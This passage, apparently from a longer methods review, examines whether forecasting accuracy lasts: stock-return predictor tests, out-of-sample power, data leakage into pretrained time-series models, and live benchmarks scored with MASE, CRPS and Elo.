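The plot shows how the result depends on the dates. To see the result of a test starting at week 51, the reader moves the zero line up to 15, and the plotted line then ends at −5. With a table that gives only a single average, the reader would need a new calculation for each starting date.

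Welch and Goyal want a predictor to be significant in-sample and reasonably good out-of-sample before they have confidence in it. The line should also drift upwards over many years, including recent decades, and not just in one unusual episode. No predictor of annual returns met all these conditions. Many owed much of their apparent success to the recession of 1973–1975, after the oil price shock. The line for the ratio of book value to market value, for example, rose until then and fell from 1975 to 2000.

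It is unclear how much weight to give the oil shock. Its three consecutive years are closer to one observation than to three, which is a reason to discount them. But a model that predicts rare crashes is valuable, and nobody could have known in advance which years to leave out. The weak results since 1975 are a stronger objection.

### How many newer predictors survived?

Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, repeated the exercise with data through 2021. They tested the original 17 variables and 29 newer ones from 26 papers published after the first study. More than a third of the newer variables were no longer significant even in-sample, although the samples included the years in which researchers had discovered them. Half of the rest performed poorly out-of-sample, so at most about ten of the 29 passed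 both tests.

In a version of *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II* with data to 2020, Welch, Goyal and Zafirov found that only five of the 46 variables were significant both in-sample and out-of-sample at the 10 percent level in at least one version of the test. One was a measure of companies' accruals, the part of reported profit that they have not yet received in cash. Its coefficient had the same sign in both halves of the sample, and its out-of-sample R² was 16.68 percent in one annual version of the test and 12.49 percent in another.

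The predictors that passed also changed. The equity share of new financing, the only annual predictor to pass out-of-sample in the original study, had an out-of-sample R² of −15.68 percent in one annual version and −0.32 percent in another. The ratio of investment to capital, which had failed with annual data, passed with quarterly data, with an R² of 2.26 percent. Passing one of these tests is therefore weak evidence that a predictor will pass the next.

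These tests are also easier to pass than a test on entirely new data. As Welch and Goyal acknowledge, their out-of-sample periods overlap with the data that researchers used to find the predictors. This should favour the predictors, so the many failures are more convincing than the few successes. *Forecast Agnostic Portfolios* describes the poor results of the newer variables as surprising, because the researchers who proposed them already knew about the out-of-sample test and a way to improve the forecasts.

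### Campbell and Thompson's restrictions

That improvement came from Campbell and Thompson, who argued that the original test was unfair to the predictors. They reasoned that no sensible investor would expect stocks to earn less than a safe investment, so a negative forecast of the difference should be set to zero. They also argued that if a fitted coefficient has the opposite sign to the one theory suggests, the investor should ignore it and use the historical average. With these restrictions, many predictors did better than the baseline.

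Campbell and Thompson also showed that a tiny R² can be valuable. An investor's gain is roughly the out-of-sample R² divided by their risk aversion. With a monthly R² of 0.3 percent and a typical risk aversion of 3, the gain is about 0.1 percent a month, or 1.2 percent a year.

Welch and Goyal accept both points but find that few predictors succeed even with the restrictions. Of the 11 predictors that were significant in-sample in monthly data, seven still had a negative out-of-sample R² with the restrictions. The other four had a negative R² over the last 30 years of the data. One of the four owed its overall success to 66 months between 1957 and 1963 in which the restrictions replaced its negative forecasts with zero.

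The rule against negative forecasts makes economic sense, but it changes the forecasts a great deal. When dividend yield was the predictor, the rule applied in 54 percent of months. It helped most in the 1980s and 1990s, when many models were pessimistic and stocks rose strongly. Campbell and Thompson proposed it after those years, so its benefit in that period isn't fully out-of-sample.

### Do out-of-sample tests miss real predictors?

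Inoue and Kilian objected more generally that when a relationship is stable, an out-of-sample test is more likely than an in-sample test to miss a real predictor. An in-sample test uses all the data to detect the relationship, whereas an out-of-sample test sets some aside for the first fit and bases its early forecasts on poorly estimated coefficients. Rossi cites a similar caution from Diebold that forecast tests are right for judging forecasts but can be a weak way to examine a specific feature of a model.

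Welch and Goyal reply that nobody would propose a predictor that was not significant in-sample, so the out-of-sample test should be judged by its power among predictors that have passed the in-sample test. They simulated histories in which the ratio of book value to market value was a real and stable predictor. The out-of-sample test detected it in 42 percent of all histories, but in 67 percent of those where the in-sample test was significant. That second rate was 77 to 85 percent for the other three predictors that were significant in the annual data.

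So the test would still miss about one in seven to one in three real predictors. If all four predictors were real and stable and the tests were independent, the chance that at most one would pass would be about 4 percent. The true chance is probably higher, because the predictors all forecast the same stock market and the tests are therefore not independent.

They also reply that if the predictors had failed only because their coefficients were poorly estimated, the forecasts should have been bad at first and improved as data accumulated. Instead, most did well early and badly later. This pattern is better evidence of instability than the average results are, because Inoue and Kilian's argument doesn't explain it.

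Welch and Goyal also report that a test rejected parameter stability for every monthly model. However, the test uses squared errors, so it also reacts to changes in volatility. Stock prices were much more volatile in the 1930s than later, which could produce a rejection even if the predictor's coefficient never changed.

### When a test does not reject

A test that fails to reject equal accuracy doesn't show that two methods are equally accurate. A predictor that truly explains 2 percent of the variation in annual stock returns would be valuable, but an analyst would need about 385 years of data for an 80 percent chance of detecting it in-sample. With 30 years of data, the expected t-statistic is only about 0.8. The poor record since 1975 is reason enough for an investor to be cautious about any one of these predictors, but it is too short to prove that the predictor stopped working.

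Even weekly forecasts of seasonal outcomes can provide too few independent comparisons. Suppose a test compares a flu model with its baseline over five winters, and each winter counts as one independent comparison. If the two methods are equally good, the chance that one of them wins all five winters is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25 percent. No result from this test could be significant at the 5 percent level, however many weekly forecasts the analyst made. The search-based model ARGO beat its baseline in all six of its test periods, which lowers the chance to about 3 percent. The yearly correlations between tweets and consumer confidence were inconclusive because they covered too few years.

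A confidence interval is more informative than a result of "not significant". In the second half of the 100-week example, the method's average advantage over the baseline was −0.1, with a 95 percent interval from −0.24 to 0.04. The interval includes zero, so we can't be sure that the method had become worse than the baseline, but it lies well below the earlier advantage of 0.3. A direct test of the 0.4 drop, with a standard error of 0.1, gives a t-statistic of 4.

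An analyst who wants to show that accuracy has lasted should therefore decide in advance on the smallest advantage worth having and check whether the whole interval lies above it. If that minimum is 0.1 and the method had kept its average lead of 0.3 in the second half, the interval would run from 0.16 to 0.44, and the method would pass. With only ten later weeks, the same average lead would give an interval from −0.06 to 0.66, and the method would not pass.

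## Live tests on outcomes that do not yet exist

The rolling tests described so far limit the data a method receives at each forecast origin. This is enough for a flu regression refitted every week, because its coefficients depend only on the training window. But developers pretrain a time-series foundation model on a large collection of series so that it can forecast new ones without further fitting. If the pretraining data run past March 2024, events in March can shape the model's forecast even when an analyst gives it data only up to the end of February.

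### How test data get into training data

*TS-Arena* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth et al., 2025) describes two forms of leakage. One is direct leakage, in which the training data contain the test series itself. This risk is common because developers train models on the same public datasets that researchers use to build benchmarks. According to *TempusBench*, a framework for testing forecasting models, this overlap inflates estimates of their accuracy.

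In indirect leakage, the training data contain a related series from the same period. Meyer and colleagues give the example of bus and metro passengers in one city. Suppose a snowstorm cut both counts for a week in March 2024. A model trained on the bus counts might match the metro pattern before the storm to the bus pattern from the same weeks and forecast the drop, although nobody could have forecast it beforehand.

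Outsiders often can't check for either kind. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (Nicolaysen, 2026) points out that Mistral AI released its Timestral family of models in October 2026 without disclosing the training data or the date it ends. Amazon names the datasets behind its model Chronos-2, but the names don't identify every series in them.

Even when the training data are clean, developers may choose between versions of a model by their benchmark scores, which fits the final choice to the test, as Garza, Rosillo and colleagues (2026) note in *Impermanent*. Some benchmarks reserve a test set that developers agree not to train on, or use obscure data. Meyer and colleagues object that any fixed dataset may end up in the training data of a later model. Testing on outcomes that haven't happened yet avoids this problem, because no model can have been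 trained on them.

### How a live test works

A live test is prequential evaluation in real time. The steps are:

1. The developer registers a model.
2. The platform sends it the latest values of each series.
3. The model returns a forecast before the next value exists, and the platform stores it.
4. The platform waits until every outcome in the forecast has arrived.
5. It scores the forecast and starts again from a later origin.

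In TS-Arena, which covers electricity data, the registration window for a series with 15-minute values lasts 14 minutes. The platform rejects later submissions. It also keeps old versions of its data, so researchers can check what a model received at each origin.

An outcome dated in the future may already be known. European power exchanges set day-ahead electricity prices at an auction the day before delivery and publish them early that afternoon. In Meyer and colleagues' paper, registration for one-day forecasts of these prices opens at 2 pm UTC, after the prices are published. If the platform dates each price by its delivery time, an outside participant could have looked up most of the answers. The models that TS-Arena runs itself receive only past values, so they could not have done this. TS-Arena's website now mentions only electricity consumption and generation. A platform could catch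 such cases by recording when each value became public, as Delphi's COVID-19 archive does.

### Two scores: MASE and CRPS

Live tests combine series with very different units, so they need a score that doesn't depend on scale. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the forecast's average error by the average error of a simple baseline in the training data:

MASE = (average of |y − ŷ| over the forecast) / (average of |y_t − y_{t−m}| over the training data)

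Here m is the length of the season, such as 7 for daily data with a weekly pattern. If forecasts miss by 4 on average in the test, and repeating last week's value missed by 5 on average in the training data, the MASE is 0.8. The baseline may still have done better than the method in the test. In a calm week its own MASE might have been 0.7, so reports should give both scores.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges a whole range of possible outcomes. If F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and y is the actual outcome, then

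CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

where 1{z ≥ y} is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. In practice, models supply quantiles, such as a value that they give the outcome a 10 percent chance of falling below. For a quantile q at level τ, the loss is τ(y − q) if the outcome is above q and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below. CRPS is approximately twice the average loss over all levels.

Suppose the outcome is 100 and three forecasts all have a median of 95:

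| Forecast | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate range | 80 | 95 | 110 | 3.7 |
| Single number | 95 | 95 | 95 | 5.0 |
| Very wide range | 50 | 95 | 140 | 7.7 |

For a single number, CRPS equals the absolute error. A sensible range improves on that, and an overly wide one makes it worse.

### Impermanent: activity on GitHub

Garza and colleagues built their live test on data from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They forecast the number of new issues, proposed changes, code uploads and stars for 400 of its most popular repositories (code projects), by the hour, day, week and month. These counts jump when a project releases a new version or attracts attention, so they are a hard test of whether accuracy lasts.

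They compared four pretrained models with seven simpler methods, and divided each score by that of a forecast of zero activity. The first snapshot, up to February 12, 2026, includes these median results:

| Model | MASE relative to zero forecast | CRPS relative to zero forecast |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM (pretrained) | 0.609 | 1.055 |
| TiRex (pretrained) | 0.757 | 2.270 |
| Moirai (pretrained) | 0.786 | 2.153 |
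| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 0.789 | 2.341 |
| Value from one season earlier | 1.272 | 2.950 |
| Theta method | 1.522 | 2.494 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 2.802 | 2.232 |

The four pretrained models had the best average ranks on both scores. But all seven simpler methods had MASE ratios above 1, meaning they did worse than a forecast of no activity, and all eleven methods had CRPS ratios above 1. Many of the hourly counts are probably zero, which makes a zero forecast hard to beat. It is still odd that Chronos-2 beats the zero forecast on MASE but has more than twice its error on CRPS, since a sensible forecast range should lower CRPS. Its ranges may be far too wide for counts that are usually zero, or the two medians may reflect different series.

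The snapshot is also small, as the protocol's start dates imply only about four or five scored forecast origins for each frequency. The monthly forecasts start on October 1, 2025, but Amazon released Chronos-2 later that month, so its earliest monthly forecast must have been made retroactively. Garza and colleagues expect the rankings to shift as results accumulate, and present the table as an illustration of what the benchmark can do.

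### Did drift overturn the rankings in LiveHouse-TS?

*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests eight pretrained models and four classical baselines using a collection of 17 public data feeds, including Bitcoin prices, the flow of the Potomac River and daily views of a Wikipedia article. The main results cover ten of the feeds from June 1 to July 1, 2026.

On three benchmarks with fixed historical data, Chronos-2 ranks first by CRPS, followed by TiRex and TimesFM-2.5. In the live test, Moirai-2.0 led with an average CRPS rank of 2.30 out of 12, while Chronos-2 averaged 7.25 and TimesFM-2.5 ranked below a classical ARIMA model. Wen and colleagues conclude that robustness to drift largely explains the change in rankings.

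However, the live test changed the datasets as well as the dates, and a model that forecasts retail sales well can forecast river levels poorly in any year. Running the same models on the same ten feeds for June 2025 would help separate the two explanations. If Chronos-2 also ranked low then, drift in 2026 could not be the cause. The test also covers only a month, which has room for about four Wikipedia forecasts that don't overlap, since each covers seven days.

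The detailed results suggest a simpler explanation. The table shows each model's average CRPS rank, its typical error and CRPS for Bitcoin, and how much its squared error varied over time for temperatures at San Francisco airport:

| Model | Average CRPS rank | Bitcoin, typical error | Bitcoin, CRPS | Airport, variability of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-2.0 | 2.30 | 0.8% | 0.008 | 0.7 |
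| Toto-1.0 | 2.95 | 1.1% | 0.010 | 3.9 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 3.90 | 1.1% | 0.010 | 1.0 |
| TiRex | 7.05 | 1.0% | 0.118 | 27.4 |
| Chronos-2 | 7.25 | 1.0% | 0.112 | 27.0 |
| ARIMA | 8.70 | 1.4% | 0.117 | 25.7 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 9.20 | 1.0% | 0.136 | 27.2 |

Chronos-2 had a slightly smaller typical error for Bitcoin than Chronos-Bolt, but its CRPS was 11 times as high. If both scores were on the same scale, Chronos-2's next-day forecasts would need a standard deviation of nearly half the Bitcoin price. The evaluation much more likely used two scales. Wen and colleagues describe two versions of the score in different appendices. Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and all four classical baselines have the larger Bitcoin scores. The five models with the smaller scores hold the top five places in the overall CRPS ranking.

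The airport figures suggest a second problem. The variability was 25.7 to 27.4 for the same seven models and 0.7 to 3.9 for the other five. One episode of huge errors, perhaps from a faulty reading, would produce this pattern if only the seven made forecasts during it. Wen and colleagues use this variability as one of their two measures of robustness to drift, so the evidence for their explanation may have the same flaw as the ranking they are trying to explain.

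They also report a comparison that avoids these problems by scoring each pair of models only on forecasts that both made, with the same scaling. Chronos-2 ranks first on CRPS in this comparison, winning 63.4 percent of its pairings, ahead of TiRex with 61.5 percent and Moirai-2.0 with 54.6 percent. Weekly CRPS rankings from the end of June to late July are consistent with this. Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS each ranked first at some point in those weeks, though none of them is in the top four of the main table.

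The reversal is therefore probably an artefact of the scoring. A more modest finding is better supported. Within the group of seven, whose figures look comparable, all three pretrained models had a lower root mean squared error than every classical baseline on eight of the ten feeds. But the pretrained models share some weaknesses. When the Potomac's flow dropped suddenly, all the models that Wen and colleagues plotted reacted too slowly and overestimated it, so agreement among several pretrained models is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

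### Testing on data from after a model's release

A quicker alternative to a live test is to use existing data that are more recent than the model. The model's training data can't contain those outcomes, but the analyst can know them, so hindsight may still influence the choice of series, settings and dates.

TS-Arena now runs live, but the results that Meyer and colleagues published come from a replay of 2025 on 186 energy series, in which each model entered on its release date. Over more than 5,000 rounds, 18 of the 20 pretrained models they tested had a lower average MASE than the seasonal baseline (0.975), and TiRex had the lowest at 0.682. The two exceptions were versions of VisionTS++, a model adapted from image recognition.

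Chronos-2 ranked first on Elo, the rating system used in chess, with 1,289 points, and TiRex ranked second with 1,270, but their 95 percent intervals overlap widely. The intervals come from replaying the same rounds in random order 500 times, so they show how much a rating depends on the order of the rounds. They give little information about how different the ratings would be in another year.

Nicolaysen combined a test on older data with one on post-release data. The outcome was the carbon intensity of electricity, in grams of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour, in nine Nordic price zones over the next 96 hours. Before running any pretrained model on it, Nicolaysen fixed the design and the analysis code and gave them a public timestamp. The first test had 361 daily origins in 2025, which the models' training data might cover. The second had 14, starting on October 16, 2026, the day after Timestral's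 release. The average percentage errors were:

| Model | 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timestral, 209 million parameters | 6.21 | 8.01 |
| Timestral, 5 million parameters | 6.25 | 8.42 |
| Chronos-2 | 6.40 | 8.49 |
| Machine-learning baseline | 7.35 | 9.22 |
| Seasonal ARIMA baseline | 7.56 | 9.33 |

In October the pretrained models were again ahead, by 0.73 to 1.33 percentage points. But Nicolaysen had calculated in advance that a test with 14 forecast origins could reliably detect only differences of about 3 points or more, and had promised to report anything smaller as "not determined". All six comparisons were therefore "not determined", even though four had p-values below 0.05. The rule is strict, but the caution is reasonable because 14 overlapping four-day forecasts cover only 17 days, and in one of the nine zones carbon intensity never changed during that time.

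The comparison also provides little evidence about contamination. The smaller Timestral model's lead over seasonal ARIMA fell by 0.39 points, from 1.31 in 2025 to 0.92 in October, with a standard error of about 0.36 on the drop. The true drop could be anywhere from zero to about 1.1 points, so contamination might account for none of the 2025 lead or most of it.

Both baselines were also at a disadvantage because their parameters came from data that ended a year before each test began, while the pretrained models received the latest 8,192 hours. Refitting the baselines might have narrowed the gap.

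Nicolaysen says the October test is not a live evaluation, because the forecasts were made after the outcomes. A live evaluation has now started, in which a program issues and timestamps forecasts every day for the 96 hours starting at midnight. It issues them a few hours after midnight, when most of that period is still to come. If the program misses a day, nobody fills in the gap later.

### Language models as forecasters

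The same contamination problem is more obvious in language models. A model trained on text from 2024 may repeat the winner of a 2023 election from its training data, and an instruction to ignore that information doesn't remove it. Lopez-Lira and Tang's trading test, whose profits faded over time, reduced this risk by using only headlines from after GPT-4's training data ended. But the outcomes, like those in Nicolaysen's October data, already existed when the researchers ran the test.

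Live tests for language models usually use questions about events. Garza and colleagues cite ForecastBench, which keeps adding questions about single future events and scores the answers as the events happen. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI agents answer questions about science, health, geopolitics and other subjects. After the autumn 2025 tournament, it surveyed 39 developers, including 29 prize winners. Metaculus concluded that when everyone uses a leading model, the software developers build around it makes a much larger difference.

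Three quarters of the survey's respondents won prizes, so it can't measure that difference precisely. But if the conclusion is right, a tournament result reflects the whole system more than the language model inside it. A developer who rewrites the surrounding software halfway through a season has entered two systems under one name. The same applies to LiveHouse-TS, where outside participants run models on their own computers and the platform receives only the forecasts.

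### What live testing costs

The main drawback of live tests is how long they take. On TS-Arena, a model gets a rank only after four weeks of results, and a one-week forecast can't be scored for a week. Detecting leads of 0.95 to 1.35 points, the size seen in 2025, would take about 40 to 75 daily forecasts, based on Nicolaysen's figures and the same formula that gave 3 points for 14 origins. Those forecasts would take six to eleven weeks and all come from a single winter. Evidence on monthly forecasts would take years, and developers replace models faster than that. Google released TimesFM 2.5 nine months after version 2.0.

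Having to wait for live results also tempts researchers to use old data. TS-Arena publishes a *Backtesting Archive* each quarter with past inputs, forecasts and outcomes, so that developers can test a new model in an afternoon. TS-Arena asks them to use only models whose training data end before the test period, and doesn't count the results as official. Once public, the archive can leak into training data like any other dataset.

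Models that join at different times are hard to compare. Suppose model A has an average error of 1.3 in a turbulent spring and 0.5 in a calm summer, for an overall average of 0.9. Model B joins in summer and has an average error of 0.6. B looks better on the leaderboard, although A was more accurate in the only season they shared. Something similar may have happened in TS-Arena's 2025 results. Chronos-2, which entered in mid-October, had a slightly higher average MASE than the smallest version of its predecessor, Chronos-Bolt, which ran all year (0.732 against 0.722). But Chronos-2's Elo rating, which uses only shared rounds, was 95 points higher, equivalent to beating the older model about 63 percent of the time.

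Comparing models only on shared forecasts solves this if there are enough of them. LiveHouse-TS requires at least 30 shared forecasts from five datasets over seven days to compare two models. Seven days will rarely include a structural break, so a new model can rank highly before it has been tested on one. Counting wins also ignores their size. In TS-Arena, TiRex had the lowest average error but came second on Elo to Chronos-2, which won more often but had larger errors when it lost.

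Live sources can also fail. Seven of the 17 feeds in LiveHouse-TS had gaps in the first month, and Wen and colleagues left all seven out of the results. If a feed tends to fail in unusual conditions, as an ocean buoy might in a storm, leaving it out makes the test easier. Filling the gaps is also risky. In one of Nicolaysen's zones, 54.5 percent of the hourly values in October were missing, and the program filled them in from neighbouring values, so more than half of that month's outcomes there were estimates.
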